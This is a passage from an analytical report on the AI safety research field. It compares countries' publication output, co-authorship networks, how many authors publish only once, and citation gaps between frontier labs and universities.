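| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | 12% | 44% | 18% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21% | 12% | 30% | 16% |

The last total is calculated from the country shares. The three editions can't show how fast the American share of the field is falling, because ETO has almost certainly changed its data, its classifier or the way it records affiliations. The reported share almost halved in two updates, and the number of American articles fell too, from about 13,500 (30% of 45,000) to 11,829 in the newest edition. Those two editions cover the same years, except that 2024 has replaced 2018, and American output grew over the period, so the number should have gone up.

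Comparing countries within the newest edition avoids this problem:

| Country | Articles, 2019–2024 | Growth over the period | Top-cited articles | Top-cited as a share of the country's articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 1,643 | 13.9% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 916 | 13.5% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 264 | 10.2% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 313 | 12.7% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 100 | 4.3% |
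| Australia | 1,186 | 177% | 230 | 19.4% |

Output grew more slowly in the United States than in any other country in ETO's top ten, so the broad field has become less American. Articles from China are about as likely to be top-cited as American ones. Articles from India are less than a third as likely, even though India's output grew fastest. Most of India's articles are recent, but that shouldn't explain much of the gap, because ETO compares each article with others from the same year.

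ETO's data on organisations is more informative about outsiders than the country figures, since a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing is at little disadvantage. Carnegie Mellon has the most articles (646), followed by Tsinghua (588) and the Chinese Academy of Sciences (494). The top ten are all large and well known, but together they appear on at most 8% of articles. Among top-cited articles, the ten leading organisations appear on up to 18%. So even in the broad field, where publishing is spread very widely, influential papers are more concentrated among leading organisations than papers overall.

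The broad definition accounts for part of that spread, because researchers almost anywhere can write about explaining ordinary models or removing bias from them. The narrow field may be much more concentrated, but ETO's data can't show whether it is.

### Authors with only one paper

Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship network offers some evidence on how many people stay in the field. It covers safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and only 22% of authors had written more than one of them. That could mean newcomers can easily publish once but struggle to continue.

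But many of the authors are probably recent entrants, since three-quarters of the safety papers in the tracker date from 2025 or 2026. Roytburg and Miller also miss second papers in journals, on arXiv or about another subject. A computer vision student who writes one paper on fairness and then goes back to vision is still in research.

A few well-connected people also help join the safety and ethics fields. In the co-authorship network, two authors are linked if they have written a paper together, and a chain of links connects people who haven't. Roytburg and Miller found that the 1% of authors with the most connections, about 46 people, were on 58% of the shortest chains between safety authors and ethics authors. Much of this would happen in any network where a few people have many co-authors. When the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 53%.

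One paper with somebody in that group links a newcomer to much of the field through a few co-authors, while a paper with two other beginners links them to almost none of it. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that computer scientists who start with an established co-author are more likely to publish again. But well-connected researchers can also choose among the most promising students, so the network alone can't show how much the connection helps.

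Publishing a safety paper has probably become easier for outsiders who have a university and an experienced co-author. The conferences accept many more safety papers than before, their acceptance rates haven't fallen, and a smaller share of the papers have links to safety organisations. The evidence is more mixed for people working alone, because arXiv's new rules make them depend on strangers and exclude the kinds of paper that take the least work and money to produce until a journal or conference accepts them. It isn't known whether outsiders' share of the papers has risen.

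### Who gets cited

Frontier labs get far more citations per paper than universities do. Strauss and colleagues compared generative AI research from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They counted both papers and citations fractionally.

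| | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five companies | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |
| Six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |

One way to summarise the difference is:

attention ratio = share of citations ÷ share of papers

The companies wrote 30% of the papers and received 60% of the citations, so the ratio of their citation share to their paper share is 2.0. For the universities, it is 0.57. These figures are for generative AI research in general, but Strauss and colleagues found that companies dominate safety and reliability research even more. In that field, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations than any of the six universities, although only Google DeepMind has written more papers than any university.

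A few heavily cited papers account for some of this. OpenAI's 64 papers average 278 citations, and averages like that usually depend on a handful of papers. Strauss and colleagues also estimated that, after allowing for subject, a company paper's odds of being among the 1% most cited were about 4.5 times those of a university paper.

Company papers may be cited more because they are better, or because they describe methods that became widely used. Researchers who build on a lab's model also tend to cite its papers, regardless of their quality. Computing power probably explains little of the gap, since Chen and colleagues found it only weakly linked to citations.

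The study's main limitation as a measure of openness is that it compares two groups of insiders. All six universities are prominent in AI, so the comparison doesn't cover a researcher in Nairobi or someone working at home. If even Stanford and MIT get much less attention than the labs, outsiders probably do too, but nobody has measured this.

Strauss and colleagues also found surprisingly few papers with coauthors from both the companies and the six universities. That seems to conflict with the tracker, where most of Google DeepMind's safety papers have a leader from outside the company. The partners may be at Mila, MATS or universities outside the six, in which case working with a lab would be less limited to the most famous American departments than one might assume.

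Outsiders may have a better chance of being noticed on subjects the labs neglect. Under fractional counting, the universities published 53 generative AI papers on misinformation and the companies published eight. The universities also published more on how models influence people's behaviour, for example through persuasion or sycophancy, with 16 papers to the companies' six. But studying such harms often requires records of how people use a product, which the companies rarely share.

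To separate fame from quality, an analyst could use the review scores that ICLR publishes. The analyst would match outsiders' papers with lab papers that had the same subject, year and average score, then compare their citations two years later. If the lab papers received three times as many citations despite equal scores from blind reviewers, fame would probably explain much of the gap, though some would still reflect quality the reviewers had missed. The analyst would also have to exclude well-known preprints, because their reviewers may have known who wrote them.

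Influence on the labs themselves needs another measure:

outsiders' share of lab citations = lab papers' citations of outsiders' safety work ÷ lab papers' citations of all safety work

If outsiders wrote 40% of safety papers and received 10% of the labs' citations, people at the labs would be reading mostly each other's work and work from elite universities. The tracker's makers suggest a similar study of whether papers from safety organisations cite independent work, but they haven't done it.

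Citations also don't capture informal influence, such as when a LessWrong post persuades a lab to change how it tests a model. Labs already publish safety reports on new models, and they could list in each one the outside research that led them to change a test or safeguard. Outsiders could then point to this influence in job applications, and analysts could count how often the research came from someone without a famous employer.
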